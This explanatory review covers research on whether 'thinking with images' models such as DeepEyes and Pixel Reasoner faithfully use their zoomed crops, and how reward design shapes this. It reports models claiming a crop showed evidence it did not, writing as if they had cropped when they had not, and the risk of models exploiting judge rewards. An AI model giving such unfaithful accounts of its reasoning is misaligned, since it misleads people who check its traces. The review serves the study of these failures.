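# Do format and outcome rewards produce faithful reasoning in models that think with images?

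## How models reason with images and how they are rewarded

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates a written answer. Before answering, some of these models now enlarge part of the image and use the enlarged region to continue their reasoning. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct answers, a required format and sometimes zooming itself. Since 2025, researchers have found that several such models give the same answers when the enlarged region is replaced with an irrelevant one, but they disagree about how much the rewards contribute to this.

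Most vision-language models have three parts, as Wu and Xie (2023) explain in *V**, a paper on visual search. A vision encoder converts the picture into numerical vectors, a projection module converts those into input for a language model, and the language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder often loses detail because developers train it on pictures 224 or 336 pixels on a side and shrink larger pictures to fit. Shrinking a photograph from 2,246 pixels wide to 336 reduces a sign 30 pixels wide to four or five pixels, which is too small to read.

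Language models handle harder questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In most earlier vision-language models, the chain was all text, and the image was supplied only once, at the start. Interleaved reasoning alternates text steps with images and ends in an answer. In 2023, Wu and Xie built a system that cropped out small objects and fed them back, but it relied on a separate search model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, do the cropping within their own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how they crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture. In one published trace, o3 detects that the writing on a notebook is upside down, rotates the photograph and then crops the lower part to read it.

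OpenAI did not disclose how it trained these models, and it has since withdrawn both from ChatGPT. Open models soon followed. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented one in May 2025, and Pixel Reasoner appeared the same year. Anyone can run and alter an open model, so the experiments on faithfulness mostly study open models rather than o3.

### One question from picture to answer

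Suppose a model has to find the colour of a cyclist's helmet in a picture of a crowded street. It receives the picture, the question and instructions that describe a crop-and-zoom tool. It first generates a text step, perhaps "the cyclist is at the far left and too small to make out", and then a tool call with the coordinates of a box. Generation pauses while ordinary image software cuts that box out of the original file, enlarges it and adds the result, called the returned image, to the model's input. The model then continues from everything so far, and either calls the tool again (Zheng and colleagues allowed up to six rounds in training) or writes a last text step and an answer.

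Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, write the text steps as $T$, the images as $V$ and the answer as $A$. With the last text step written out, a trace with $n$ returned images is:

$$(T_1, V_1, T_2, V_2, \dots, T_n, V_n, T_{n+1}, A)$$

When $n$ is zero the model has answered directly, from one text step and no tool.

The original picture stays in the input throughout. A crop can restore detail that was lost when the picture was shrunk, but if the detail survived, the model can answer from the whole picture and the crop adds nothing. The model writes every $T$ and the $A$, while outside software supplies every $V$, so an experimenter can make the software return a different region or a black rectangle and let the model continue.

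### The test questions

Most of these experiments use questions about small objects in large pictures. Wu and Xie's V* Bench has 191 such questions, on photographs that average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. In 115 the model must name an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and in 76 it must say where one object lies relative to another. Each question has two or four options, so random guessing scores 36%; people score 99%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision model, scored 55% in late 2023. By April 2025 OpenAI was reporting 95.7% and calling the benchmark largely solved. DeepEyes, a far smaller model that Zheng and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 90.1%, up from 71.2% for the original model.

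HR-Bench uses larger images. In *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 200 images at 8K resolution and wrote 100 questions about single objects and 100 about the relative positions of several objects. They cropped the same images around the relevant objects to make a 4K version. They asked each question once per answer option, rotating the order of the options each time, and averaged the results, because models can be sensitive to that order. People scored 87% and the best model of the time scored 63%.

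These tests are small. One question on V* Bench is worth about half a percentage point, so a two-point gap between conditions is a difference of four questions.

### Warm starts and group scores

Developers start with a general vision-language model and use reinforcement learning to teach it interleaved reasoning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A complete attempt, from first step to answer, is called a rollout.

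Some developers first give the model a warm start, which is supervised training on example traces. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, shows why. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), its developers first trained a version without example traces, found that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and so trained the full model on example traces before reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues gave DeepEyes no warm start. In their early attempts, the model rarely zoomed, and when it did, it often picked poor regions. They then selected training questions on which a crop would help and added an extra reward for zooming.

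The scoring usually runs through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others on the same question. If $G$ rollouts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

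$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Zheng and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question. If 12 are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73.

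When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, except that Zheng and colleagues leave out the returned images because the model did not write them. A sentence that misdescribes a crop therefore gets as much credit as the correct answer that follows it. The advantages also depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all 16 rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Adding the same bonus to all 16 rewards raises their mean by that amount, so the advantages don't change.

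### What the reward pays for

The reward $r$ is normally a sum of several terms. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used two main ones, weighted equally. The outcome reward, which DeepSeek calls an accuracy reward, is given for a correct final answer, however the model reached it. The format reward is given for output in a required layout, in this case with the reasoning between a pair of designated tags. A few lines of code can check the layout without checking whether the reasoning makes sense.

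Neither the format reward nor the outcome reward involves images. Zheng and colleagues kept both and added a tool-use bonus for rollouts that zoom in at least once and answer correctly. The bonus doesn't depend on what the crop shows, so a rollout that zooms in on empty sky and then answers correctly gets the full bonus.

A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematics in which a second model scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. For images, a process reward might reward a crop that contains the object in question. CodeV, another open crop-and-zoom model, was trained with this kind of reward, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. The drawback is that judging the steps requires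 either hand-drawn boxes around the right objects or a judge model, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. DeepSeek had seen this happen with learned reward models, so it kept them out of R1's reasoning training.

The literature does not use these names consistently. Liu and colleagues blame unfaithful reasoning on a reward that "solely incentivizes the format of interleaved vision-text cues". Their fuller account makes clear that they mean a reward for including zoomed images, which is a tool-use bonus rather than a reward for tags. DeepEyes has a separate term for each, so a developer could drop either one, and dropping the reward for tags would leave the incentive to zoom intact. Below, *format reward* means a reward for layout only.

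### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the program's real reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

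Human reviewers therefore cannot measure faithfulness by reading traces, because they end up rating plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring explanations against human-provided correct labels, since a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. A model can reason from its crop and get the answer wrong, or ignore the crop and get it right, so accuracy does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails, and a verdict of "not faithful" on those grounds provides very little information.

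Researchers working on images have adapted the definition in somewhat conflicting ways. Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if what it writes after a crop is consistent with what the crop shows. By this definition, a model that crops the wrong region and reports that the object isn't there is faithful. Liu and colleagues require that the text and the images each have a causal effect on the answer, and that each contain enough information to derive the *correct* answer. The model with the wrong crop fails the second requirement. That requirement also depends on the correct label, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude, and it is probably better read as a measure of crop quality.

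If a crop shows the helmet, a reader can check the colour by eye, whether or not the model used the crop. But if the model did not use it, the reader has no reason to trust the next answer because the crop was good, or to doubt this one because the crop was bad.

### Influence, evidence and need

We can ask three separate questions about a returned image: whether it influenced the answer, whether it contained the evidence for the answer, and whether it was needed at all.

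Zhao and colleagues replaced the crop that the tool returned with a random crop or a black image. On a question whose answer was Mickey Mouse, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner both still described the target as visible in the replacement image and answered correctly.

Anyone can look at the crop and see that it did not contain the evidence. It was evidently not needed either, since the model answered correctly without it. The model may have picked up the character from the whole picture or guessed, and one question is not enough to tell which. Over many questions, researchers can compare a model's accuracy when it is offered a tool with its tool-free accuracy, which is its score when it is not. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, instead examine single rollouts, measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options just before each tool call.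 If the model is already nearly certain of the correct option, a state they call saturation, even a perfect crop can hardly help.

Measuring how an image influences the answer requires a comparison. The black image cannot have supplied the answer, but that does not establish what effect the real crop would have had. Running the model with and without the tool does not isolate the image's effect because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the call alone can change the answer. After writing that it will zoom in on the character's face, a model may become more confident in its existing guess, whatever the tool returns. Wang and colleagues therefore keep everything up to and including the call fixed and vary only the image.

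If the answer stays the same in that comparison, the zoomed-in image had no influence on it. This may be harmless, since the model may already have found the answer in the whole picture, making the zoom unnecessary. The Mickey Mouse case is worse because two models reported, in their intermediate text, seeing something in an image that did not show it.

CodeV makes the opposite mistake on the same question. Its first crop covered the right area, but CodeV wrote that the target was not in the crop and answered "Mickey Mouse" only after more zooms.

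## What happens when the returned images are corrupted

The Mickey Mouse case is a single question, and a model could ignore the crop there but depend on it elsewhere. To measure how much returned images matter in general, researchers corrupt them on every question in a benchmark and count how many answers change. Liu and colleagues did this with DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. In a separate run, they corrupted the text steps instead for comparison.

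### Corrupting the text and the images separately

To corrupt an image, the researchers randomly shifted and rescaled the box the model had asked for until it barely overlapped the original, then returned the contents of the new box. To corrupt the text, they gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and told it to introduce exactly one mistake that matched one of the wrong options. GPT-4o had to repeat the mistake wherever the reasoning mentioned the same fact. For example, a green cart might become a black cart throughout the text.

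The textual effect is the change in accuracy when they corrupt the text and keep the images. The visual effect is the change when they corrupt the images and keep the text. With $A$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(T), V] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V]$$

$$\mathrm{VE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and $do(\cdot)$ marks the part the experimenters replaced. A large negative number means many correct answers depended on that part.

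On V* Bench, the textual effect was −13.09 points for DeepEyes and −8.20 for Pixel Reasoner, while the visual effect was −1.05 and −1.64 points, respectively. Results on HR-Bench were similar, with textual effects between −3.16 and −13.25 points and visual effects between −0.75 and +0.12. All of the average textual effects were statistically significant, and none of the average visual effects were.

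It helps to turn the percentages back into questions. DeepEyes zoomed in on all 191 questions of V* Bench, so −1.05 points is a net loss of two. Liu and colleagues tested significance with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the corruption did nothing, each of those changes should be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. They report $p = 0.6875$ for DeepEyes. By arithmetic, that fits four answers lost and two gained, since the chance of six coin tosses splitting at least as unevenly as four to two is

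$$\frac{2 \times (1 + 6 + 15)}{64} = 0.6875$$

By the same arithmetic, Pixel Reasoner, which zoomed in on 183 of the questions, lost four correct answers and gained one. Corrupting the text, by contrast, reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by a net 25.

The visual effect on V* Bench is small, but the benchmark has too few questions to show that it is zero. At least six answers would have to change, all in the same direction, for the test to give a p-value below 0.05. Six answers is 3.1 points, so the test would usually miss a true effect of one or two points. HR-Bench has 800 items, but they carry less information than 800 separate questions would, because each question appears four times.

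A mislocated crop might also be an unusually mild corruption, for example if the new region happens to contain something useful, so Liu and colleagues tried two others. Replacing each crop with random noise changed accuracy on V* Bench by −0.52 points for DeepEyes and +0.55 for Pixel Reasoner. Covering only the relevant object inside the crop, using the benchmark's hand-drawn boxes, changed accuracy by −0.52 and −1.09 points respectively. (Where the crop had missed the object, they covered a random patch.) None of these differences was significant. The only significant result for either model was a two-point drop for Pixel Reasoner under noise on the single-object questions of HR-Bench 8K, and chance would produce about one such result in this many comparisons.

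A third model, which Liu and colleagues trained themselves with a different reward, had a larger visual effect on V* Bench.

### Whether the tool improves accuracy at all

Wang and colleagues tested more models, and in more ways. Besides DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner they used Mini-o3, whose developers trained it for long visual searches; Thyme, which crops by writing Python code; and two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They began by comparing each model's accuracy with the tool to its tool-free accuracy. To get the latter, they swapped the tool instructions for a short request to reason step by step and disabled the tool, keeping the weights and the sampling settings the same. They then put the tool back and replaced every crop with a random crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. On V* Bench the results, in per cent, were:

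| Model | No tool | Tool, real crops | Tool, random crops | Rollouts that hit the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes gained nothing from the tool on V* Bench, and on the other four benchmarks the tool changed its score by between −1.4 and 0 points. The other five models gained between 3.0 and 6.9 points on V* Bench, but their results on the other benchmarks varied much more. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a set of open-ended questions about small targets among many distractors, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 questions about real-world scenes.

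Since the call alone can change an answer, the random crops are needed to test what the images add.

### Random crops throughout the rollout

In the random-crop test, unlike the one Liu and colleagues ran, the model keeps generating after each bad crop, so it can change its text, call the tool again or give up. DeepEyes did none of these. It made one call per question, the same as with real crops, and got one more question right. Thyme's small change means very little because it calls the tool only about once every ten questions on V* Bench, which left almost nothing to corrupt.

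Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V* Bench, but random crops lowered its accuracy on MME-RealWorld-Lite from 64.4% to 49.3%, five points below its accuracy without tools. The V* Bench result therefore doesn't show that Pixel Reasoner ignores its crops in general.

Accuracy collapsed for Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models, mostly because they kept calling the tool again. They often wrote that the crop did not match the request, then made another call. Mini-o3 went from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1. The limit was 12, and a rollout that reached it without an answer counted as wrong. On a question about the material of a glove, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and tried a different box. DeepEyes, given pure noise on the same question, described the glove as blue, smooth and pliable, and answered "rubber".

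To see how much of the collapse was due to missing answers, Wang and colleagues repeated the test but forced each model to answer once it reached the limit. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3. They conclude that the remaining drop at least partly reflects lost visual evidence, but acknowledge that other reactions to the bad crops may contribute.

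Those other reactions probably account for a large part of the drop in accuracy. If the random crops only withheld evidence, we would expect a model to fall back to roughly its tool-free accuracy. Even with a forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points below its tool-free accuracy of 84.2%. Mini-o3 scored 46 points below its own. A long run of irrelevant images therefore seems to reduce accuracy by more than the missing evidence would.

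The type of corruption also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images, about twice its score with random crops. In one published trace, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models can handle obvious corruption but are misled by plausible crops. This does not explain why Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.8% with random noise, which is just as obvious. Of the three types of corruption, black images gave Mini-o3 its lowest score, 13.6%.

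Repeat runs with different random seeds changed these three models' scores by up to eight points, far less than the drops. The drops are therefore strong evidence that the returned images influence what these models do next, but weaker evidence about how much of the answer normally comes from the crop.

### Measuring one image at a time

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of individual crops on three of the models. They stopped the rollout at a given point, appended the marker that opens an answer, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, rescaled to sum to one. The probability gap $g$ is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, a model that gives the correct option 0.7 and the strongest wrong option 0.2 has a gap of 0.5.

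They took this reading before call $i$, after the call with its real crop, and after the same call with an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the picture, averaging over three irrelevant crops. The visual evidence gain is the difference between the two changes:

$$\mathrm{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\mathrm{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\mathrm{irrelevant}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\mathrm{real}} - g_i^{\mathrm{irrelevant}}$$

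Whatever the call does by itself cancels out.

For DeepEyes on V* Bench, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a call with the real crop. It still rose by 0.359 when the crop was irrelevant, which is about 87% of the apparent benefit, so the visual evidence gain was only 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053.

| Model | Rise with real crop | Rise with irrelevant crop | Visual evidence gain | Calls already saturated | Gain on other calls |
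|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 64% | 0.55 |

(The gains come from unrounded figures, so the last digit can differ from a subtraction.)

Wang and colleagues count a call as saturated if the gap was already above 0.95, meaning the model was almost certain of the correct option before the call. A visual evidence gain near zero on such a call means only that the call was unnecessary. Nearly two thirds of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were saturated, but on the rest the gain from the real crop averaged 0.55, which is often enough to change the answer.

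Its crops could also do harm. The average gain was +0.28 in rollouts that ended in a correct answer and −0.20 in those that ended in a wrong one. The negative gain means that the real crop moved the model further from the correct option than an irrelevant crop did. A crop that misleads the model still influences its answer, as a helpful one does.

DeepEyes seems to make slight and occasional use of its crops, so Wang and colleagues' description of it as "structurally inactive", meaning that its crops contribute nothing beyond the call, is a little too strong. The visual evidence gain was within 0.01 of zero in 81% of its calls, but larger than 0.1 in one direction or the other in 13%. On unsaturated calls its average was 0.10, slightly above the 0.08 of Mini-o3, which Wang and colleagues count among the models that do use visual information. This comparison somewhat favors DeepEyes, because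 Mini-o3 makes many late calls that contribute little. On unsaturated first calls alone, Mini-o3 averages 0.135 and DeepEyes 0.096. Slight and occasional use also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a handful of DeepEyes' answers changed when they corrupted its crops.

The measure has two acknowledged limits. It captures the model's immediate preference among the options, before the model writes anything further about the crop, so it is a local estimate and not the full effect on the final answer. It also requires access to token probabilities, so researchers outside OpenAI cannot compute it for o3.

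### Which rollouts produce the gain in accuracy

Wang and colleagues then used these readings to sort every rollout into one of four groups. The first group contains rollouts with no tool call. If the model was saturated before its first call, or if no crop had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01, they labeled the rollout "calling without looking". If some crop helped but the model kept calling the tool after it became saturated, or reached the call limit, they labeled it "looking without planning". They labeled all other rollouts "calibrated".

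Each group's contribution is its share of rollouts multiplied by the average difference between accuracy with the tool and without it on those questions, and the contributions add up to the model's total gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated group made up 20.9% of rollouts and the tool raised accuracy on them by 36.2 points, so the group contributed 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share on V* Bench, with its contribution in points in brackets.

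| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

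Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool use, because a benchmark gain suggests that the tool helps broadly when a minority of rollouts produces most of the gain. They suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes this, but did not test it. The pattern also appeared on HR-Bench 4K, where calibrated rollouts made up 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts and contributed 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain. The rollout text gives some independent support for the labels. The model had written its final answer before the first call in about 58% of the "calling without looking" rollouts, compared with about 28% of the calibrated ones.

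The claim holds up well for Qwen3-VL-8B and less well for Mini-o3. Mini-o3's calibrated rollouts made up 45% of the total and accounted for 60% of the gain, so the gain was not very concentrated in them. The average improvement was 7.3 points in that group and 5.5 points in the "calling without looking" group, where by definition the crops should have contributed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that the tool-free answers come from separate rollouts, so a model can assign very high confidence to the right option in one and miss it in the other. That explanation is fair, but it means some of the credited gain is variation between runs.

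The label "calling without looking" also covers some rollouts in which the model used the crop. The probability gap is defined relative to the correct option, so a crop that pushes the model firmly towards a wrong option has a negative visual evidence gain. If that is the only crop, the rollout falls below the 0.01 threshold and gets the same label as one in which the model ignored the crop. The share of rollouts with this label is therefore an upper bound on how often the crops had no effect. A rollout can only count as calibrated if some crop moved the model towards the correct answer, so we should expect that group to have good results.

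### Does an unchanged answer mean unfaithful reasoning?

Liu and colleagues infer from the gap between the two effects that the models rely on text and largely ignore visual evidence. The comparison is unfair because the two corruptions differ in strength. The altered text supports a specific wrong option, while a mislocated crop usually just lacks the right object and supports no particular option. This mismatch must account for some of the difference between −13.09 and −1.05. A fairer comparison would use either a crop edited to make the cart black or text with the colour deleted and not replaced.

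The textual effect may also overstate how much the models rely on their own reasoning. A model that would normally take a cart's colour straight from the picture might still go along with "the cart is black" in its own trace, much as chatbots go along with a user's mistaken claim. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical vision-language models, calls this a deference confound and argues that earlier tests of reasoning text do not control for it. Liu and colleagues adapted one of the tests it names, by Lanham and colleagues.

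Holding the text fixed also makes the visual effect harder to interpret. Text that the model wrote after seeing a real crop may repeat what the crop showed, so the model can reach the same answer without the image. Wang and colleagues decided against replaying finished rollouts with new images for this reason. The risk is greatest in rollouts with several crops, and DeepEyes normally makes only one. DeepEyes' result was also almost the same when it could write new text after each random crop, so repeated text is unlikely to explain it. Liu and colleagues describe their test as a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal identification.

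None of this changes the finding that DeepEyes answers about equally well when its crops are corrupted. But that finding doesn't necessarily mean the model's reasoning is unfaithful, because it can still use the original image, which is enough to answer an easy question.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, show that the effect of corrupting crops depends heavily on the questions. They wrote 300 questions about details too small to make out in the whole picture; nearly all the targets cover less than 1% of it. They tested nine large models with real crops and with black ones. With black crops, the models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% on V* Bench, but none scored above 15.4% on the new questions, close to their scores with no picture. When black crops replaced real ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97.4% to 84.3% on V* Bench and from 56.0% to 12.0% on VisualNeedle. The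 same model can therefore look as if it depends on its crops only a little or completely, and a small drop on V* Bench may just mean that the whole picture was enough to answer the questions.

However, this does not fully account for DeepEyes. All nine of those models lost between 5 and 21 points on V* Bench when the crops were blacked out, so crops can make some difference on that benchmark. Some of the loss may be due to repeated calls, as with Mini-o3, but Chen and colleagues did not separate out that effect. VisualProbe is better evidence because the whole picture was clearly not enough on most of its questions, and the real crops still did not help. DeepEyes scored 42.9% there with or without its tool and 44.2% with random crops.

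The studies also report different accuracies for DeepEyes with real crops on V* Bench. Liu and colleagues report 89.0% and Wang and colleagues 83.3%, although both set the sampling temperature to zero. The difference is about 11 questions, several times larger than the visual effect either group is trying to detect. They may have used different prompts, image settings or answer checks. A smaller oddity is that the audit reports an average of 1.0 calls per question for DeepEyes but classifies 19.4% of its rollouts as "no call". Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, and in both studies corrupting the crops lowers DeepEyes's accuracy on V* Bench by about a point at most.

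A model that reads its crops carefully can also produce a null result if the real crop missed the object, because replacing it with another crop that misses the object changes nothing. Corruption tests cannot distinguish this model from one that ignores good crops unless the experimenters know what the real crop contained.

Zhao and colleagues got around this by choosing what the crops showed. On V* Bench, they replaced the model's first crop with either one centred on the target or a random one that did not contain it, then checked whether the next text step described the target as visible. DeepEyes did so at almost the same rate in both cases, for 98.8% of the crops without the target and 98.4% of the crops with it. Pixel Reasoner wrongly reported the target in 56.9% of the crops that lacked it, so it responded to the difference, though not reliably. CodeV almost never reported an absent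 target, but it denied that the target was present in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

This is more direct evidence of unfaithfulness than an unchanged score. Looking back at the original photograph could explain how DeepEyes got the answer that the glove is rubber, but not why it wrote, immediately after zooming in on noise, that the zoom confirmed it. Its statement about the glove "in the image" might refer to the original photograph, which would make it true, but a reader following the trace would wrongly take it as a report on the enlarged region.

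## Whether the cropped images contain the evidence

Zhao and colleagues chose each crop, so they knew what it showed. When a model picks its own crops, researchers usually have another vision-language model, called a judge, decide whether the crops show what the question asks about. This test doesn't change anything in the rollout, so it measures whether the evidence was in the crops but not whether the model used it.

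### Relevance and sufficiency

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge and scored each set of crops in two ways. For relevance, GPT-4o received the question, the crops with their coordinates, and the model's answer. It had to split the answer into claims and reply "Yes" only if the crops supported every one. For sufficiency, it did not receive the model's answer. It had to answer the question itself from the crops and their coordinates, or reply "I don't know". If $J_R$ is the verdict on relevance, $J_S$ is GPT-4o's own answer and $A_{GT}$ is the correct one, then

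$$\mathrm{Rel}(V, A) = \mathbb{1}[J_R(V, A) = \text{Yes}]$$

$$\mathrm{Suf}(V) = \mathbb{1}[J_S(V) = A_{GT}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They ran each judgement five times and took the majority. A wrong answer can still have relevant crops, if the crops support the mistake. Sufficiency doesn't depend on the model's answer at all.

The scores, in per cent of the questions on which the model zoomed in, were:

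| Questions | DeepEyes, relevance | DeepEyes, sufficiency | Pixel Reasoner, relevance | Pixel Reasoner, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, one object's attribute | 75.73 | 85.44 | 35.13 | 45.04 |
| V* Bench, spatial relation | 10.45 | 19.40 | 12.50 | 34.72 |
| V* Bench, all | 50.00 | 59.41 | 26.23 | 40.98 |
| HR-Bench 4K, all | 38.12 | 44.12 | 32.39 | 41.55 |
| HR-Bench 8K, all | 24.45 | 25.84 | 21.87 | 33.97 |

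On V* Bench, then, the crops supported DeepEyes's answer half the time and Pixel Reasoner's about a quarter of the time, although both models answered nearly nine questions in ten correctly. (DeepEyes's percentages there fit 170 questions, not the 191 in the corruption test. Depending on how the other 21 would have scored, its sufficiency could be anywhere from 53% to 64%.)

The scores fall sharply on spatial questions, probably in large part because of crop size. DeepEyes's crops covered 0.74% of the picture on average, which on a typical V* Bench photograph is a square about 160 pixels wide. A spatial question involves two objects, but DeepEyes normally crops the picture only once, and a crop that small rarely contains both. Pixel Reasoner's crops covered 9.9% of the picture, but Liu and colleagues found they often included a lot of unrelated content.

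DeepEyes nevertheless answered 66 of the 76 spatial questions correctly. GPT-4o rated the crops sufficient on only 13 of the 67 questions it assessed. Even if DeepEyes got all 13 of those and the nine unrated questions right, the crop was not enough for the other 44 correct answers. On those questions, DeepEyes either guessed or took at least some of the evidence from the original image.

A model can reasonably use the original picture as well as its crops. To decide whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, for example, it could zoom in on the dog to confirm what it is and find the bicycle in the whole picture. Sufficiency requires that the crops alone be enough to answer the question, but these models always have the original picture too. A low sufficiency score on spatial questions is therefore weaker evidence against a model than a low score on questions about one object.

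### How reliable the judge is

To check GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues labelled every V* Bench trace from three models by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 90.07% of the relevance judgements and 90.81% of the sufficiency judgements. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For relevance, $p_e$ was about 0.50 and kappa was 0.80. For sufficiency, kappa was 0.81. Kappa was lower on samples from HR-Bench, between 0.70 and 0.77.

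These values are good, but the remaining errors affect the two models unequally. Pixel Reasoner's relevance is 37% by the human labels, 11 points above GPT-4o's figure, while DeepEyes's is 54%, four points above. GPT-4o's labels therefore overstate the gap between the models. Changing the judge or its settings shifts the results by about as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, or with GPT-4o at other temperatures or with a reworded prompt, DeepEyes's sufficiency ranged from 55% to 65% and Pixel Reasoner's from 46% to 52%. DeepEyes scored higher every time, so the order is reliable, but a difference of five points is weak evidence.

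### A looser test

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a looser test in *CodeV*. They gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object that the question mentions. A rollout passed if any of its crops did, and on a spatial question a crop had to show only one of the two objects. Among the V* Bench questions that each model answered correctly, 57% of DeepEyes's rollouts and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed. In the rest, the model answered correctly without a crop that clearly showed any object in the question.

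They also report the share of *all* questions on which the model both answered correctly and had a passing crop, which gives lower numbers:

| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 49.7% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 34.1% | 20.1% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Thyme's scores mostly reflect how rarely it zooms. Hou and colleagues found that it often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it hadn't run the code to make one. This is also unfaithful, but it is a different failure from cropping the wrong part of the image.

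The V* Bench results are more reliable than those on HR-Bench 8K, and the drop between the two is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues attribute it to small regions being hard to find in very large pictures. But their test is easier to pass than the sufficiency test used by Liu and colleagues, so it should give higher scores, yet it gives much lower ones on HR-Bench 8K. Liu and colleagues found DeepEyes's crops sufficient on about 26% of HR-Bench 8K questions, and their human labels support this. For both results to hold, DeepEyes would have to answer about three quarters of those questions wrongly, but it answers about 70% of the benchmark correctly. It seems more likely that the set-ups differed, perhaps in the size of the images each judge received.

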